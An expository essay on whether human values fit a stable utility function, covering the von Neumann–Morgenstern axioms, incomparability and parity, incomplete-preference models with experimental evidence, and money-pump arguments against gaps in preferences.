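# Are human values stable utility functions? Unsettled values, moral change and accountability

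## What it means to say that values form a utility function

A utility function assigns numbers to options so that the option a person prefers always has the higher number. Economists and decision theorists have long used such functions to represent what people want, and many AI researchers now use them, or similar functions, to represent what people value. Some philosophers, psychologists and AI researchers doubt that human values have this form. Some of them add that unsettled values make moral change possible, and their opponents answer that people can trust and blame one another only if values mostly stay the same. Much of the dispute depends on what a utility function is and what follows from having one.

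Suppose a woman, Ruth, ate beef for thirty years and stopped at fifty. Perhaps she had always cared whether animals suffer, but believed that the cattle near her lived well until she read something that convinced her otherwise. In that case, only her beliefs changed. Or perhaps she had known all along how cattle live, and it did not bother her much until she was fifty. In that case, her values changed. Someone who saw only her shopping could not tell which had happened. Cadilhac, Asher and colleagues point out in *Preference Change* that most formal models of rational action assume that preferences change only when beliefs do, so these models allow only the first explanation.

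### Preference, value and utility

A preference ranks one option against another. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry on preferences treats them as subjective comparative evaluations of the form "Agent A prefers X to Y". Ruth, at fifty, prefers bean stew to beef.

A value is a standard for judging options, such as honesty or kindness to animals. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) calls preference a "thin" concept, because it records that one option is better but not why. Values such as health, beauty or helpfulness are "thick" because they mix description with evaluation. To call an act helpful, one has to work out what the other person was trying to do and whether the act brought it closer. The difference matters when a new option appears. Ruth and her neighbour both prefer stew to beef, she out of kindness to animals and he because of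 his cholesterol. If they were offered beef grown in a laboratory, with the same fat but no animal involved, they would probably choose differently, because it removes her reason for avoiding beef but not his.

Utility is only the number that the function assigns to an outcome, and it need not measure pleasure or self-interest. A person who cares a great deal about strangers can have a utility function, just as a miser can. The utility picture also allows for people valuing many different things. The AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky writes in Read the Sequences' *Fake Utility Functions* that a utility function "can contain an arbitrary number of terms", and he thinks any function that captured human values would have a great many.

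The numbers in a utility function can record which of two things a person ranks higher without measuring an amount of value in each. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Value Theory* (2008) gives reasons to doubt that "better" means having more of something, as "taller" means having more height. One can opener may be better than another even if there is no such thing as can-opener value for it to have more of.

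### The four axioms

If a person can rank all of a finite set of options without loops, a utility function can represent that ranking. Such a function records only the order of the options, so the numbers 0, 0.7 and 1 represent the same ranking of three options as 0, 0.1 and 1. To measure how far apart options are in value, Frank Ramsey in 1926 and John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern in 1944 used lotteries, which give one outcome with some probability and another outcome otherwise.

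A ≽ B means that a person finds A at least as good as B, A ~ B means that the person is indifferent between them, and {pA, (1 − p)B} is a lottery that gives A with probability p and B otherwise. The von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms are four conditions on a person's preferences among options, which may themselves be lotteries.

1. Completeness: the person can compare any two options. For any A and B, either A ≽ B or B ≽ A.
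2. Transitivity: the comparisons line up. If A ≽ B and B ≽ C, then A ≽ C.
3. Continuity: some lottery between the best and the worst option is exactly as good as the one in the middle. If A ≽ B ≽ C, there is a probability p such that {pA, (1 − p)C} ~ B.
4. Independence: mixing the same third option into both sides, in the same proportion, leaves their order alone. For any C and any p above 0, A ≽ B if and only if {pA, (1 − p)C} ≽ {pB, (1 − p)C}.

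All four have critics. On completeness, the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* (2015) asks whether anyone must be able to compare two more people learning to read with two more people reaching the age of sixty. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Preferences* retells an old example against transitivity, involving a thousand cups of coffee, each with one more grain of sugar than the one before. Nobody can taste the difference between neighbouring cups, so the drinker is indifferent between them, but she clearly prefers the first cup to the last.

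Continuity seems wrong to people who say they wouldn't accept any risk of death, however small, for ten dollars. The usual reply is that they would cross a road to pick up a ten-dollar bill, even though crossing carries a small risk of death.

The French economist Maurice Allais described the best-known problem with independence in 1953. In one version, one of a hundred numbered tickets is drawn. The first choice is between $2,400 for certain and a gamble that pays $2,500 on 33 of the tickets, $2,400 on 66 and nothing on the last one. Many people take the certain money. The second choice is between a gamble that pays $2,400 on 34 tickets and one that pays $2,500 on 33, with nothing on the rest. Many of the same people choose the $2,500 gamble. The two choices differ only in what those 66 tickets pay, which is $2,400 in the first and nothing in the second. Within each choice they pay the same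 under either option, so under independence they should not affect which option a person prefers, and no assignment of utilities to the sums of money fits both answers.

### What the theorem proves

Von Neumann and Morgenstern proved that a person's preferences satisfy the four axioms if and only if there is a function u, from outcomes to numbers, such that she always ranks lotteries by their expected utility. A lottery's expected utility is the sum of its outcomes' utilities, each multiplied by the outcome's probability: EU(L) = Σ pₖ · u(Oₖ).

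Suppose Ruth, at fifty, is considering three dinners. She ranks beef from an animal that lived well highest, beef from an animal that suffered lowest, and bean stew in between. We give the best dinner a utility of 1 and the worst a utility of 0. We then offer her a lottery between the two beef dinners and raise the chance of the better one until she likes the lottery and the stew equally. If this happens at 70%, the lottery has an expected utility of 0.7 × 1 + 0.3 × 0 = 0.7, so the stew also has a utility of 0.7.

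That answer commits her to others, such as her choice between two gambles. The first gives her an even chance of stew or the worst dinner, and the second gives her a 40% chance of the best dinner and a 60% chance of the worst. By independence, she can replace the stew with the lottery she finds equally good, so the first gamble is worth the same to her as a 35% chance of the best dinner and a 65% chance of the worst. The axioms therefore require her to choose the second.

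The choice of 0 and 1 was arbitrary. If we multiply every number by 20 and add 10, the dinners score 10, 24 and 30, and the stew is still seven tenths of the way from the lowest score to the highest. Multiplying by any positive number and adding any constant leaves the preferences represented unchanged. So an outcome has a utility only relative to other outcomes, and Ruth's 0.7 doesn't show whether she enjoys stew more than her neighbour does.

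With these numbers, we can distinguish Ruth's two histories. In the belief story, her utilities are the same at forty and at fifty. At forty she thinks there is a 95% chance that the local beef comes from an animal that lived well, so beef has an expected utility of 0.95 and beats the stew. By fifty she puts the chance at 20%, so beef falls to 0.2 and she eats the stew. In the other story, she puts the chance at 20% throughout, but her utility for beef from an animal that suffered changes. At forty it is 0.9, with the stew at 0.7 and beef from an animal that lived well at 1 as before, so the local beef has an expected utility of 0.2 × 1 + 0.8 × 0.9 = 0.92. By fifty her utility for beef from an animal that suffered has dropped from above the stew to 0, and no rescaling can undo that change in order. Her shopping is identical in both stories, but we could have told them apart by asking her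 at forty whether she would eat beef that she knew came from an animal that suffered.

### Four claims that the theorem does not settle

According to the theorem, numbers can represent someone's preferences *if* those preferences meet the conditions. People often draw stronger conclusions from it, and they use the phrase "having a utility function" for at least four different claims.

The behavioural claim is that people choose as if they were maximising a utility function. Allais's example counts against a strict version of this claim if the outcomes are sums of money. A defender can reply by describing the outcomes in more detail. Winning nothing after turning down a certain $2,400 is worse than merely winning nothing, because of the regret, and the choices fit a utility function again once the outcomes include that regret. But as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on decision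 theory notes, a defender can explain away any violation this way. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues make a similar point about someone who buys ten apples and then two oranges. A function that assigns a utility of one to exactly that sequence of purchases explains it perfectly but doesn't help predict what she will buy next. The behavioural claim therefore has content only if we limit what counts as an outcome or how complicated the function can be, and with such limits it is at best approximately true.

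A stronger, psychological claim is that something in a person's head works like a utility function and causes her choices. Nothing in the theorem supports this. Many economists use "preference" as a name for patterns of choice. Most philosophers and decision theorists take preferences to be judgements that explain choices, but even on their view the person has only a set of comparisons, and a theorist works out the numbers from them. Some researchers instead treat utility or reward as a real quantity, such as pleasure or a biological signal, that generates the preferences. They may be right about some choices, but the evidence would have to come from psychology, and psychologists have found a good deal of evidence that people construct preferences while choosing.

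The normative claim is that rationality requires a person to have preferences that a utility function can represent. Abram Demski, who writes on AI alignment, summarises the theorem as "rational decision making is best-average-case decision making". That follows only if the axioms are requirements of rationality, which the theorem assumes and cannot prove. The standard argument for the axioms is that someone who breaks them can be led through a series of trades to a certain loss. Many philosophers reject completeness as a requirement, on the ground that rationality governs the judgements a person makes and does not oblige her to make one about everything. Showing that people break the axioms does not refute the normative claim, since people can be irrational. Even if the claim is true, it places very little constraint on anyone's morals, since a man who consistently ranks cruelty above kindness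 can satisfy all four axioms.

The stability claim is that the function stays the same over time. The axioms do not involve time, so Ruth could satisfy all of them at forty and again at fifty with different functions. Stability is an extra assumption, and economists have sometimes argued for it directly. In *De Gustibus Non Est Disputandum* (1977), George Stigler and Gary Becker proposed that apparent changes of taste are really changes in circumstances. On their account, a man who throws out a jacket that has gone out of fashion still wants to stand out socially, but now needs a different jacket to do so. One could similarly suppose that, in the second version of Ruth's story, she always wanted a clear conscience and beef stopped being compatible with one. But if she learned nothing new, this does not explain why that changed. Like the redescription about regret, it starts to look like one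 that is available whatever happens and so explains little.

### Three ways for values to be loose

Doubts about utility functions are often raised together, but no established term covers them all. "Value looseness" is a working term for the extent to which a person's values leave comparisons undecided, depend on context, or stay open to revision. A person's values can have any one of these features without the others, and the features conflict with different parts of the claim that values form a utility function.

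Completeness rules out preferential gaps, which are pairs of options where a person neither prefers one nor is indifferent between them. Ruth, for example, might be unable to rank moving to be near her daughter against staying to run an animal shelter, yet not regard the two as equally good. Whether such gaps exist depends partly on what a preference is. If it is only a pattern of choice, then Ruth prefers moving if she packs her bags to go, and completeness holds automatically. If it is a judgement, she may pack without having judged moving to be better. One way to represent her preferences is with a set of utility functions, some of which rank moving higher and others staying.

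Context-dependent preferences conflict with an assumption behind the axioms, that there is a single ranking for them to describe. Writing A ≽ B assumes that the preference stays the same however the question is worded and whatever else is on offer. When the preference does vary, it can violate transitivity. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the case of a buyer who compares cars A and B by speed, B and C by safety, and A and C by looks. She may well prefer A to B, B to C, and C to A. Some philosophers, including Larry Temkin, see no reason why her preferences must be transitive. John Broome replies that if the setting changes what the buyer is getting, the description of the car should include the setting, and if it does not, transitivity still holds. His reply saves the axiom, but a ranking of cars-in-settings is much less useful for predicting what she will buy in a new setting.

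Openness to revision conflicts only with the claim that values are stable, not with any of the axioms. A person who revises her values may have complete and transitive preferences every day of her life, while someone else could have the same gaps in their preferences from age twenty to eighty. One borderline case matters for moral change. Suppose that at fifty Ruth prefers a plate of stew to beef from an animal that suffered. If she preferred the beef at forty, she has reversed a ranking, but if she had no settled view then, she has only filled a gap.

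## Options that people cannot rank

A person who hesitates between two options may have a preferential gap or may just be indifferent, and an observer can't easily tell which. Philosophers test for this by slightly improving one option and seeing whether that settles the choice.

### The small-improvement argument

The best-known case comes from the philosopher Joseph Raz. Suppose Nora could have a successful career as a lawyer or as a clarinettist. She has thought hard about it, and neither career seems better to her than the other. Then the law firm raises its offer by a thousand dollars a year. The legal career is now clearly better than it was. If law and music had been equally good, the extra money would have made law the better choice. But Nora is as torn as before, so the two careers were not equally good.

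The philosopher Ruth Chang named this the small-improvement argument. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Incommensurable Values* gives her general version, in which A is the legal career, B is the musical career and A+ is the improved legal career:

1. A is neither better nor worse than B.
2. A+ is better than A.
3. A+ is not better than B.
4. Therefore A is not better than B, worse than B or equally as good as B.

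All the comparisons must concern the same thing, such as how good each career would be for Nora overall. If she compared only pay, law would presumably rank higher and there would be no puzzle.

This version of the argument is about which career is better. In 1958, R. Duncan Luce presented an earlier version about preferences, which he credited to Howard Raiffa. The two versions can reach different conclusions, since Nora might have no preference even if one career would in fact be better for her.

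Both versions assume that whatever beats A also beats anything equal to A. Preferences can violate this even when they are complete, as the thousand cups of coffee show. Suppose the drinker can taste a difference of a hundred grains of sugar but nothing smaller. She is indifferent between cup 120 and cup 60, and between cup 60 and cup 1, but she prefers cup 1 to cup 120. Cup 1 is therefore an improvement on cup 120 that still does not beat cup 60, yet she has a view on every pair. Nora's difficulty seems different, because she can easily tell law from music. Van Hees, Jitendranath and Luttens (2025), in *Small amendment arguments*, worked out the exact conditions under which such arguments reveal incompleteness, and concluded that they need not reveal any obstacle to choosing rationally.

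### Why the careers resist ranking

Raz's own explanation is that the careers are incomparable, meaning that neither is better than the other and they are not equal. This fits the case, because if the careers were not equal to begin with, an extra thousand dollars need not make one better than the other. He thinks Nora is still justified in choosing either career, because she has good reasons for each and neither is worse.

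But law and music seem comparable in extreme cases. If Nora played so badly that she could hardly find work, law would be better. Chang's "chaining argument" starts from a case like this. We can imagine the bad musical career improving in tiny steps, perhaps one more concert a year, until it becomes the successful one. Chang holds that a small change in a single respect cannot make two very different things incomparable if they were comparable before. The bad musical career is comparable with law, so the slightly better one is too, and so on up to the successful one. If the two successful careers are comparable, but neither is better and they are not equal, some fourth relation must hold between them. Chang calls this relation parity, or being "on a par".

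Elson (2014), in *Heaps and Chains*, objects that Chang's argument looks like the ancient puzzle about heaps. Removing one grain never seems to stop a heap from being a heap, but removing enough grains does. "Comparable" may be vague in the same way as "heap". Chang anticipated the objection and denies that her argument depends on vagueness. Still, her claim about small steps is supported by the fact that no single step seems to matter, and the same is true of grains. Boot also rejects the argument for parity and thinks that the small-improvement argument supports Raz's view.

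Chang thinks that a choice can be objectively rational only if some positive relation holds between the options, so Nora could rationally choose either career if the two are on a par but not if they are incomparable. On Raz's view, she could rationally choose either even if they are incomparable.

John Broome thinks that both of them mistake vagueness for something more unusual. Some men are neither clearly bald nor clearly not bald, and counting their hairs would not settle the question. Similarly, it may be indeterminate whether a career in law is better than one in music, worse or equally good. Premises 1 and 3 of the small-improvement argument would then be neither true nor false, and the conclusion would not follow. Chang grants that the argument on its own is consistent with vagueness, but she replies that vagueness leaves nothing to settle once we stipulate how to use the word. No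 further question remains after we decide to call a borderline man bald, whereas Nora would still wonder which career to take even if we decided to call the legal one "better".

Broome also argues that vagueness leaves no room for real gaps. Suppose we rank possible legal careers from dreadful to magnificent and compare each with Nora's career in music. Music is better than the worst of them and worse than the best. Suppose also that there is a stretch in the middle where neither is better. Its upper edge is presumably blurred, so near the edge there is a legal career that is definitely not worse than music, but it is unclear whether it is better. Under Broome's "collapsing principle", if it is false that music is better, and not false that law is better, then law is better. This would settle the unclear cases and make the edge sharp. Broome finds a sharp edge implausible, so he concludes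 that the whole middle stretch is vague. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy lists several published counterexamples to the principle, so this argument is weaker than it looks. The vagueness view is still simpler, since everyone already accepts that words are vague.

Nora may not know which career is better. Someone who cannot tell which of two distant towers is taller probably still won't be able to tell after a builder adds an inch to one of them. Ignorance could likewise explain why Nora still cannot choose after the firm raises its offer, and there is a lot she doesn't know, such as whether she would get on with her colleagues. But she might be unable to rank the careers even if she knew in full detail how each life would go. Derek Parfit thought that some comparisons would stay imprecise even "if we knew the full facts". Anyone who disagrees has to believe in a further fact about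 which life is better that no description of the two lives would reveal, and this is hard to believe, though also hard to refute.

The case does not show which of these explanations is correct, but the question about utility functions does not depend on that, because completeness is a condition on preferences. Wlodek Rabinowicz has proposed that two things are on a par when it is rationally permissible to prefer either one. On his account, Nora could prefer law and her sister music, both could have complete preferences, and the careers could still be on a par. Johan Gustafsson objects that if Chang's argument works for value, a similar one works for preferences. Either way, we need evidence about people to know whether they have gaps in their preferences.

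### Utility without completeness

Von Neumann and Morgenstern themselves admitted that it might be more realistic to allow for people who can neither rank two options nor call them equally desirable. Robert Aumann developed a theory without completeness in 1962, and Juan Dubra, Fabio Maccheroni and Efe Ok extended and clarified it in 2004. They replace the single utility function with a set of functions, U. The rule is that

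A ≽ B if and only if EU(A) ≥ EU(B) for every function u in U.

If some utility functions in the set rank A above B and others rank B above A, the person has a preference gap between A and B. If the set contains only one function, the model reduces to von Neumann and Morgenstern's.

Suppose Nora's set has two functions. One, u₁, gives a lot of weight to security, and the other, u₂, gives a lot to artistic satisfaction.

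| Career | u₁ | u₂ |
|---|---|---|
| Law | 8 | 3 |
| Music | 4 | 7 |
| Improved law | 8.5 | 3.5 |

Law scores higher than music on u₁ and lower on u₂, so Nora cannot rank them. Improved law scores higher than law on both, so she prefers it to law. But improved law still scores lower than music on u₂, 3.5 against 7, so she cannot rank those two either. This is the pattern in Raz's case, and it is consistent. She would be indifferent between law and another career only if the other career also scored exactly 8 on u₁ and 3 on u₂.

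A single function could match every ranking that Nora does have. If we add her two scores, law gets 11 and improved law gets 12, which is the right order. But music also gets 11, so the sum implies that she is indifferent between law and music and prefers improved law to music, although she holds neither view.

The size of the improvement needed to close Nora's gap gives a rough measure of this kind of value looseness. With the two scales fixed, let w be the weight on u₁, with the rest on u₂. Law then scores 8w + 3(1 − w) = 3 + 5w, and music scores 4w + 7(1 − w) = 7 − 3w, so they tie when w is 0.5. Improved law scores 3.5 + 5w and beats music whenever w is above 0.4375. If Nora regards every weight from 0 to 1 as reasonable, she still cannot rank improved law against music. If she has narrowed the weight to between 0.45 and 0.6, she cannot rank the original law option against music, because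 0.5 lies inside that range, but the small improvement closes the gap because she prefers improved law at every weight she takes seriously.

Setting w at 0.5 would produce a single ranking, but it would also be a judgement about how much Nora should care about security. Burone and Decancq (2026) make this point about measures of well-being in *Incomplete Preferences, Well-Being Measurement, and the Identification of the Worst-Off*. When people's preferences are incomplete, the data give a range for each person's well-being, and any method that turns these ranges into a complete ranking involves a normative choice.

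A person who cannot rank some options can still be committed to many other preferences. Suppose Nora could also become a teacher, which scores 5 on u₁ and 4 on u₂. She cannot rank teaching against law, or against music. But a coin toss between law and music has an expected utility of 6 on u₁ and 5 on u₂, both higher than teaching's scores. So she prefers the toss to teaching, although she prefers neither outcome of the toss to teaching. Whether such preferences are irrational depends partly on whether someone could exploit them.

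People can be unable to rank options because of their beliefs as well as their tastes. In Truman Bewley's model, a person has one utility function but a set of probability distributions, and she prefers A to B only if A has higher expected utility under all of them. She may therefore be unable to rank two bets even if she knows exactly what she wants.

### Looking for gaps in the laboratory

If an experimenter asks Nora to choose, she will, and her choice will look like a preference. Nielsen and Rigotti (2022), in *Revealed Incomplete Preferences*, therefore let people decline to rank options. In their main sample, 639 Americans recruited online compared gambles on whether a dictionary's word of the day would be a verb. One gamble paid $11 if it was a verb and $9 if it was not, while another paid $2 if it was and $14 if it was not. For each of 50 pairs, participants could rank either gamble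 higher, rank them "exactly the same", or say that they did not know how they ranked them. Software then used the answers to estimate each person's preferences and pick a gamble for them from a pair they never saw. It ignored the pairs marked "don't know", so participants had a reason to give that answer when unsure.

In this experiment, 39% of participants said "don't know" at least once, and they did so for an average of 3.3 pairs out of 50. Those answers made up about 3% of all comparisons. Participants seemed to distinguish not knowing from indifference. When a gamble was paired with itself, 93% called the two the same and fewer than 1% said "don't know". They tended to be indifferent when the payoffs were similar and unsure when the payoffs were very different. We would expect this pattern if Nora's trouble with law and music differs from the drinker's trouble with sugar.

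The same people also chose between the same gambles without the option of declining. Of these forced choices, 4.0% violated transitivity, compared with 1.7% of the strict preferences they gave when free to decline. Gaps and indifference explain only part of this difference. Pairs that the participant had marked as the same or unknown were involved in 29% of the violations, but also in 22% of the consistent choices. Forced comparisons, including those used to train AI systems, may therefore contain some rankings that people do not hold.

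Nielsen and Rigotti also found that participants who had stated a strict preference picked the other gamble 14% of the time when forced to choose. If these reversals count as hidden gaps, the share of participants with incomplete preferences is much higher, at 98%. But random slips would produce almost the same result. With a 14% chance of a slip on each of about 45 pairs, more than 99% of people would reverse at least once. Better evidence for hidden gaps is that reversals were most common on the pairs that other participants marked "don't know", with correlations of about 0.8. Even so, people may slip more often on difficult questions, and Nielsen and Rigotti acknowledge that they cannot separate gaps from random variation in choice.

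Someone who says "don't know" may also want a mixture of the two options. A person with complete preferences can like a coin toss between two bets better than either bet alone, just as an investor may hold two stocks to limit her losses. Halevy, Walker-Jones and Zrill (2025), in *Difficult Decisions*, point out that Nielsen and Rigotti's participants could not express such a preference to the software.

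Cettolin and Riedl (2019), in *Revealed preferences under uncertainty*, tried to separate hedging from gaps in people's preferences. Participants could choose between lotteries with known odds and a bet on the colour of a ball from an urn whose mix of colours they did not know, or let chance decide. About half of them behaved in a way that standard models with complete preferences do not allow. A further experiment measured how much such people would pay to let chance decide. Someone who prefers this should pay at least a little for it, while someone who cannot rank the options has no reason to. About half of this group behaved as if they had gaps and about a third as if they liked randomising, while the rest fitted both descriptions. If the groups in the two experiments were alike, roughly a quarter of all participants showed signs of gaps that a taste for randomising would not explain.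 Cettolin and Riedl also ruled out choice mistakes and the kind of intransitive indifference in the coffee example as explanations of the overall pattern.

Halevy and colleagues designed a stricter test, in which 218 students in Toronto bet on which of two shapes was larger. For each shape, students stated how high the chance of winning a lottery would have to be for them to swap their bet for it. They could give a range instead of a single number, and if a lottery's chance of winning fell within that range, a coin toss decided whether they got the lottery or kept the bet. They could also split a bet between the two shapes in any proportion.

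Suppose a student gives a range of 45% to 55% for each shape. Offered a lottery with a 54% chance of the prize, she would rather toss a coin between it and her bet on the left shape than take it outright, and she makes the same choice with the right shape. If she likes hedging and finds each toss at least as good as the lottery, she should also find an even mixture of the two tosses at least as good as the lottery. But that mixture gives her the lottery half the time and each bet a quarter of the time. Exactly one of the bets wins, so her overall chance of the prize is 0.5 × 54% + 25% = 52%, which is worse than 54%. A taste for hedging therefore cannot explain her answers, but they make sense if she accepted the tosses because she could not rank the options.

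Students divided their bets in 63% of rounds. Indifference could explain 32% of these rounds, and a taste for hedging could explain another 38%. The remaining 30% fitted neither explanation. Halevy and colleagues treat this share as a lower bound on gaps in preferences, because someone with gaps can also give answers that happen to fit complete preferences. Some of the unexplained rounds may be mistakes, although students who did well on a quiz about the rules gave similar results.

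One comparison in the experiment resembles Nora's problem. Students saw a pair of squares in one round and a pair of rectangles with almost the same areas in another. They bet correctly about equally often, averaging 58% for the squares and 55% for the rectangles. But half of them put both chances at exactly 50% for the squares, as an indifferent person would, and only 18% did so for the rectangles. The share who gave a range was 32% for the squares and 54% for the rectangles. Comparing rectangles requires weighing height against width, while squares can be compared by one side alone.

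The students all wanted the prize and were unsure only about which shape was larger, so their gaps came from beliefs. Nora's gap seems to come from her tastes, at least after we have told her how each career would go. Nielsen and Rigotti have some evidence on this. They gave about 300 new participants the same gambles but told them the odds, and 37% still said "don't know" at least once, compared with 39% before. Uncertainty about the odds therefore explains little of the original result, and they conclude that people were mostly unsure how much risk they wanted to take.

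Gaps in people's preferences may also appear when there is no gamble. In *Choice, deferral, and consistency*, Costa-Gomes, Cueva and colleagues (2022) asked people to choose between headsets and let some of them pay a small amount to put off the decision. According to Nielsen and Rigotti, 35% did so. For most of these people, a model with transitive but incomplete preferences fitted better than ordinary utility maximisation. But people may also put off a decision to keep their options open or to think for longer.

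None of these experiments involved careers or moral choices. A rate of 3% for simple gambles over money is weak evidence of how often people would have gaps between, for example, a duty to a parent and a duty to a friend. Nielsen and Rigotti did find that 76% of participants said "don't know" at least once when the payoffs in some questions were hidden or took complicated arithmetic to work out. But those participants lacked information or had trouble working it out, whereas Nora's problem was supposed to remain when she had all the information. The experiments also cannot show whether Raz, Chang or Broome is right about value, since a person might say "don't know" on any of their views.

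A theory that allows gaps in people's preferences can also fit almost any behaviour if it allows enough of them, because a person with no preferences at all would be consistent with any choice. *Are People Maximizing an Incomplete Preference?* (Ribeiro and Cajueiro, 2025) shows that even checking whether a set of observed choices fits some incomplete preference becomes computationally hard. Choices alone are therefore weak evidence for gaps, and a good test needs something more, such as a "don't know" answer that people have a reason to give honestly.

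## Whether an agent without a utility function can be exploited

Even if people have gaps in their preferences, it may be a mistake to have them. The main argument for this view is that a trader could profit from anyone whose preferences do not fit a utility function, by offering her a series of trades that leads her to pay for something she could have kept for free. Philosophers call such a series a money pump. Johan Gustafsson gives the most thorough defence of the argument in *Money-Pump Arguments* (2022).

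### Trading in a circle

In Gustafsson's first example, set in 1955, a dean has three contracts for a job candidate. A full professor earns $5,000, an associate professor $5,500 and an assistant professor $6,000. The candidate prefers full to associate and associate to assistant, because each better title is worth a $500 lower salary to her. But she prefers assistant to full, because $1,000 is too much to give up. She starts with the full professorship. The dean lets her swap it for the assistant post, then the associate post, then the full professorship again, and charges her $20 for each swap. She ends up with her original contract and $60 less, and the dean can repeat the same trades.

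If she knows that these three offers are coming, she can avoid being exploited by reasoning backwards from the last one. She would accept the third offer, so accepting the second would take her back to the full professorship $60 poorer. She therefore accepts only the first offer and ends up as an assistant professor who has paid $20, which she prefers to where she began.

The dean can get round this by asking for money at the start. He offers to leave her alone for $20. If she refuses, he will offer her the associate post for free, and if she refuses that, he will offer her the assistant post for free and then stop. She knows that she would take the assistant post if offered it. She prefers the associate post to the assistant post, so she would take the associate post when he offered it. Refusing to pay would therefore leave her an associate professor. She would rather pay $20 and stay a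 full professor, so she pays, even though she could have stayed one for free by refusing all three offers.

This version needs several premises. The candidate knows every offer in advance, since otherwise the dean might profit only from knowing more than she does. She would pay at least a little to get something she prefers. She chooses rationally at each step and expects to keep doing so, at least as long as she has made no mistakes. She also considers only the options still open to her, which Gustafsson calls decision-tree separability. A forum post, *Money pump arguments assume memoryless agents*, objects that this amounts to assuming the agent has no memory. The candidate may remember everything, but under separability an option she has lost gives her no reason to choose one way or the other.

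Gustafsson thinks it does not matter that few people will ever meet such a dean, because whether someone's preferences are rational cannot depend on whom she happens to meet.

He uses a similar scheme to defend independence. Suppose a man prefers $1 million for certain to an even chance of $3 million, but prefers a one-in-three chance of $3 million to a two-in-three chance of $1 million. The second pair is the first pair with a one-in-three chance of nothing mixed into both sides, so his preferences violate independence. He holds the one-in-three chance of $3 million, which comes in two stages. He first enters a draw that he has a two-in-three chance of winning, and if he wins, a coin toss decides whether he gets the money. Before the draw, a trader offers to go away for a small fee. If the man refuses and wins the draw, the trader will offer him $1 million in place of the coin toss, and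 he knows that he would accept. Refusing would therefore give him a two-in-three chance of $1 million. He prefers his original gamble minus the fee, so he pays the trader and is left with the gamble he already had.

Gustafsson finds only something close to a money pump against people who violate continuity. Such a person pays a fixed sum for a change in probability that the trader can make as small as they like.

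### A weaker pump for gaps

Completeness is harder to defend in this way. Nora, who could not rank a career in law against one in music, has accepted the legal job. The legal job is A, the musical career is B, and A-minus is the same legal job with $1,000 a year less. She prefers A to A-minus but cannot rank either of them against B. If someone offers her B in exchange for A, she may accept, since she does not prefer A to B. She may then accept A-minus in exchange for B for the same reason. She would end up with A-minus, although she could have kept A.

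But Nora's preferences don't make her accept either swap. If she stops at B, she has lost nothing by her own standards, and the trader may have gained nothing. The candidate had to pay the dean because each alternative led to something she liked less. Nora could lose money only by making two arbitrary choices in an unlucky order.

Gustafsson therefore builds a pump that forces Nora to pay. A recruiter tells her that he will make up to four offers, stopping as soon as she accepts one:

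1. Pay $1,000 and keep the legal job.
2. Pay $2,000 and keep the legal job.
3. Swap the legal job for the musical career.
4. Swap the legal job for the musical career and pay $1,000.

Suppose a woman with a legal job receives up to four offers in turn, and accepting one ends the sequence. The first would leave her in law but $1,000 poorer, the second in law but $2,000 poorer, the third in music for free, and the fourth in music but $1,000 poorer. If she refuses all four, she keeps the legal job for free. Suppose also that none of these sums is large enough to settle her choice between law and music. At the fourth offer, she could go either way. Refusing the third therefore risks paying $1,000 for a musical career she could have had for free, and cannot lead to anything she prefers to music. If she avoids risks of this kind, she will accept the third offer. Her choice at the second offer is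 then between music and law at a loss of $2,000, and again she could go either way. Refusing the first offer therefore risks losing $2,000 instead of $1,000, and cannot lead to anything she prefers to law at a loss of $1,000. So she accepts the first offer and pays $1,000 to stay in a job she could have kept for free.

This depends on a principle of precaution, under which Nora must not take a path that might end worse than the alternative and cannot end better. Gustafsson derives it from the simpler case. Going from A to B to A-minus is irrational, because Nora ends up with A-minus when she could have kept A. If her preferences are rational, one of the two steps must be irrational. The second step cannot be, because under separability she should compare only B and A-minus, and she does not prefer B. So the first step is irrational. A choice cannot become irrational because of what she happens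 to do later, so giving up A for B was irrational even if she would have stopped at B.

This result is surprising because Nora is allowed to choose music over law if those are the only options, but not if someone will later offer her a worse legal job, even if she is certain that she would turn it down. Gustafsson replies that this objection works only if she has some reason to turn the worse job down, which separability rules out.

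He thinks a limited mind could have complete preferences. A calculator stores very few sums but can work out any that someone enters, and a person could likewise be disposed to rank any two options when she compares them. Nora therefore can't defend the gap in her preferences by saying that she has never considered most pairs of careers. She has considered law and music, and still has no ranking of them.

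### Sticking to a plan

The philosopher Edward McClennen suggested in 1990 that a rational person can be resolute, which means choosing a plan and following it even when she would otherwise prefer to do something else. The candidate could decide to refuse every offer and keep her full professorship. When the dean finally offers the assistant post, she would prefer to take it but would refuse because of her plan.

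Gustafsson finds six versions of this idea and rejects them all. He thinks it is irrational for the candidate to refuse the assistant post if she still prefers it when the offer comes, because her preference is supposed to reflect everything she cares about, including any value she sees in keeping to plans. If adopting the plan makes her stop wanting the assistant post, the dean cannot exploit her, but only because she has given up the preferences that the argument was meant to criticise.

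These replies are strong in the candidate's case, because her plan requires her to refuse something she wants, but Nora can avoid a loss without doing that. In *There are no coherence theorems* (2023), the philosopher Elliott Thornley proposes a rule for agents like her: never choose an option that you like less than one you turned down earlier. Suppose Nora gives up A for B and is then offered A-minus. She remembers that she turned down A, which she prefers to A-minus, so she keeps B. This doesn't go against her preferences, because she doesn't prefer A-minus to B. She can end up with A or B but never with A-minus.

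The rule also protects her from the recruiter. Once she refuses to pay $1,000, it stops her from paying $2,000. If she then turns down the musical career when it is free, it stops her from paying for it later. So if she refuses the first offer, she can only end up with the legal job or the musical career, and she pays nothing in either case. This removes the risk that made her pay.

Thornley shows that the rule never requires an agent to act against its preferences if the agent has transitive strict preferences, knows what offers are coming and can reason backwards from the last one. Suppose the rule forbade A-minus and the only other option were even worse. By transitivity, that option would also be worse than A, so an agent with foresight would have kept A.

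Petersen (2023), in *Invulnerable Incomplete Preferences*, turns the idea into a formal rule for choosing between plans. He proves that an agent following it never accepts a sure loss or passes up a sure gain, even when chance affects some of what happens. Instead of full transitivity, his proofs assume that the agent's preferences contain no cycle in which it likes each option at least as much as the next and at least one option strictly more than the next. Bradley (2015), in *A Note on Incompleteness, Transitivity and Suzumura Consistency*, holds that rationality requires this condition but not completeness or transitivity.

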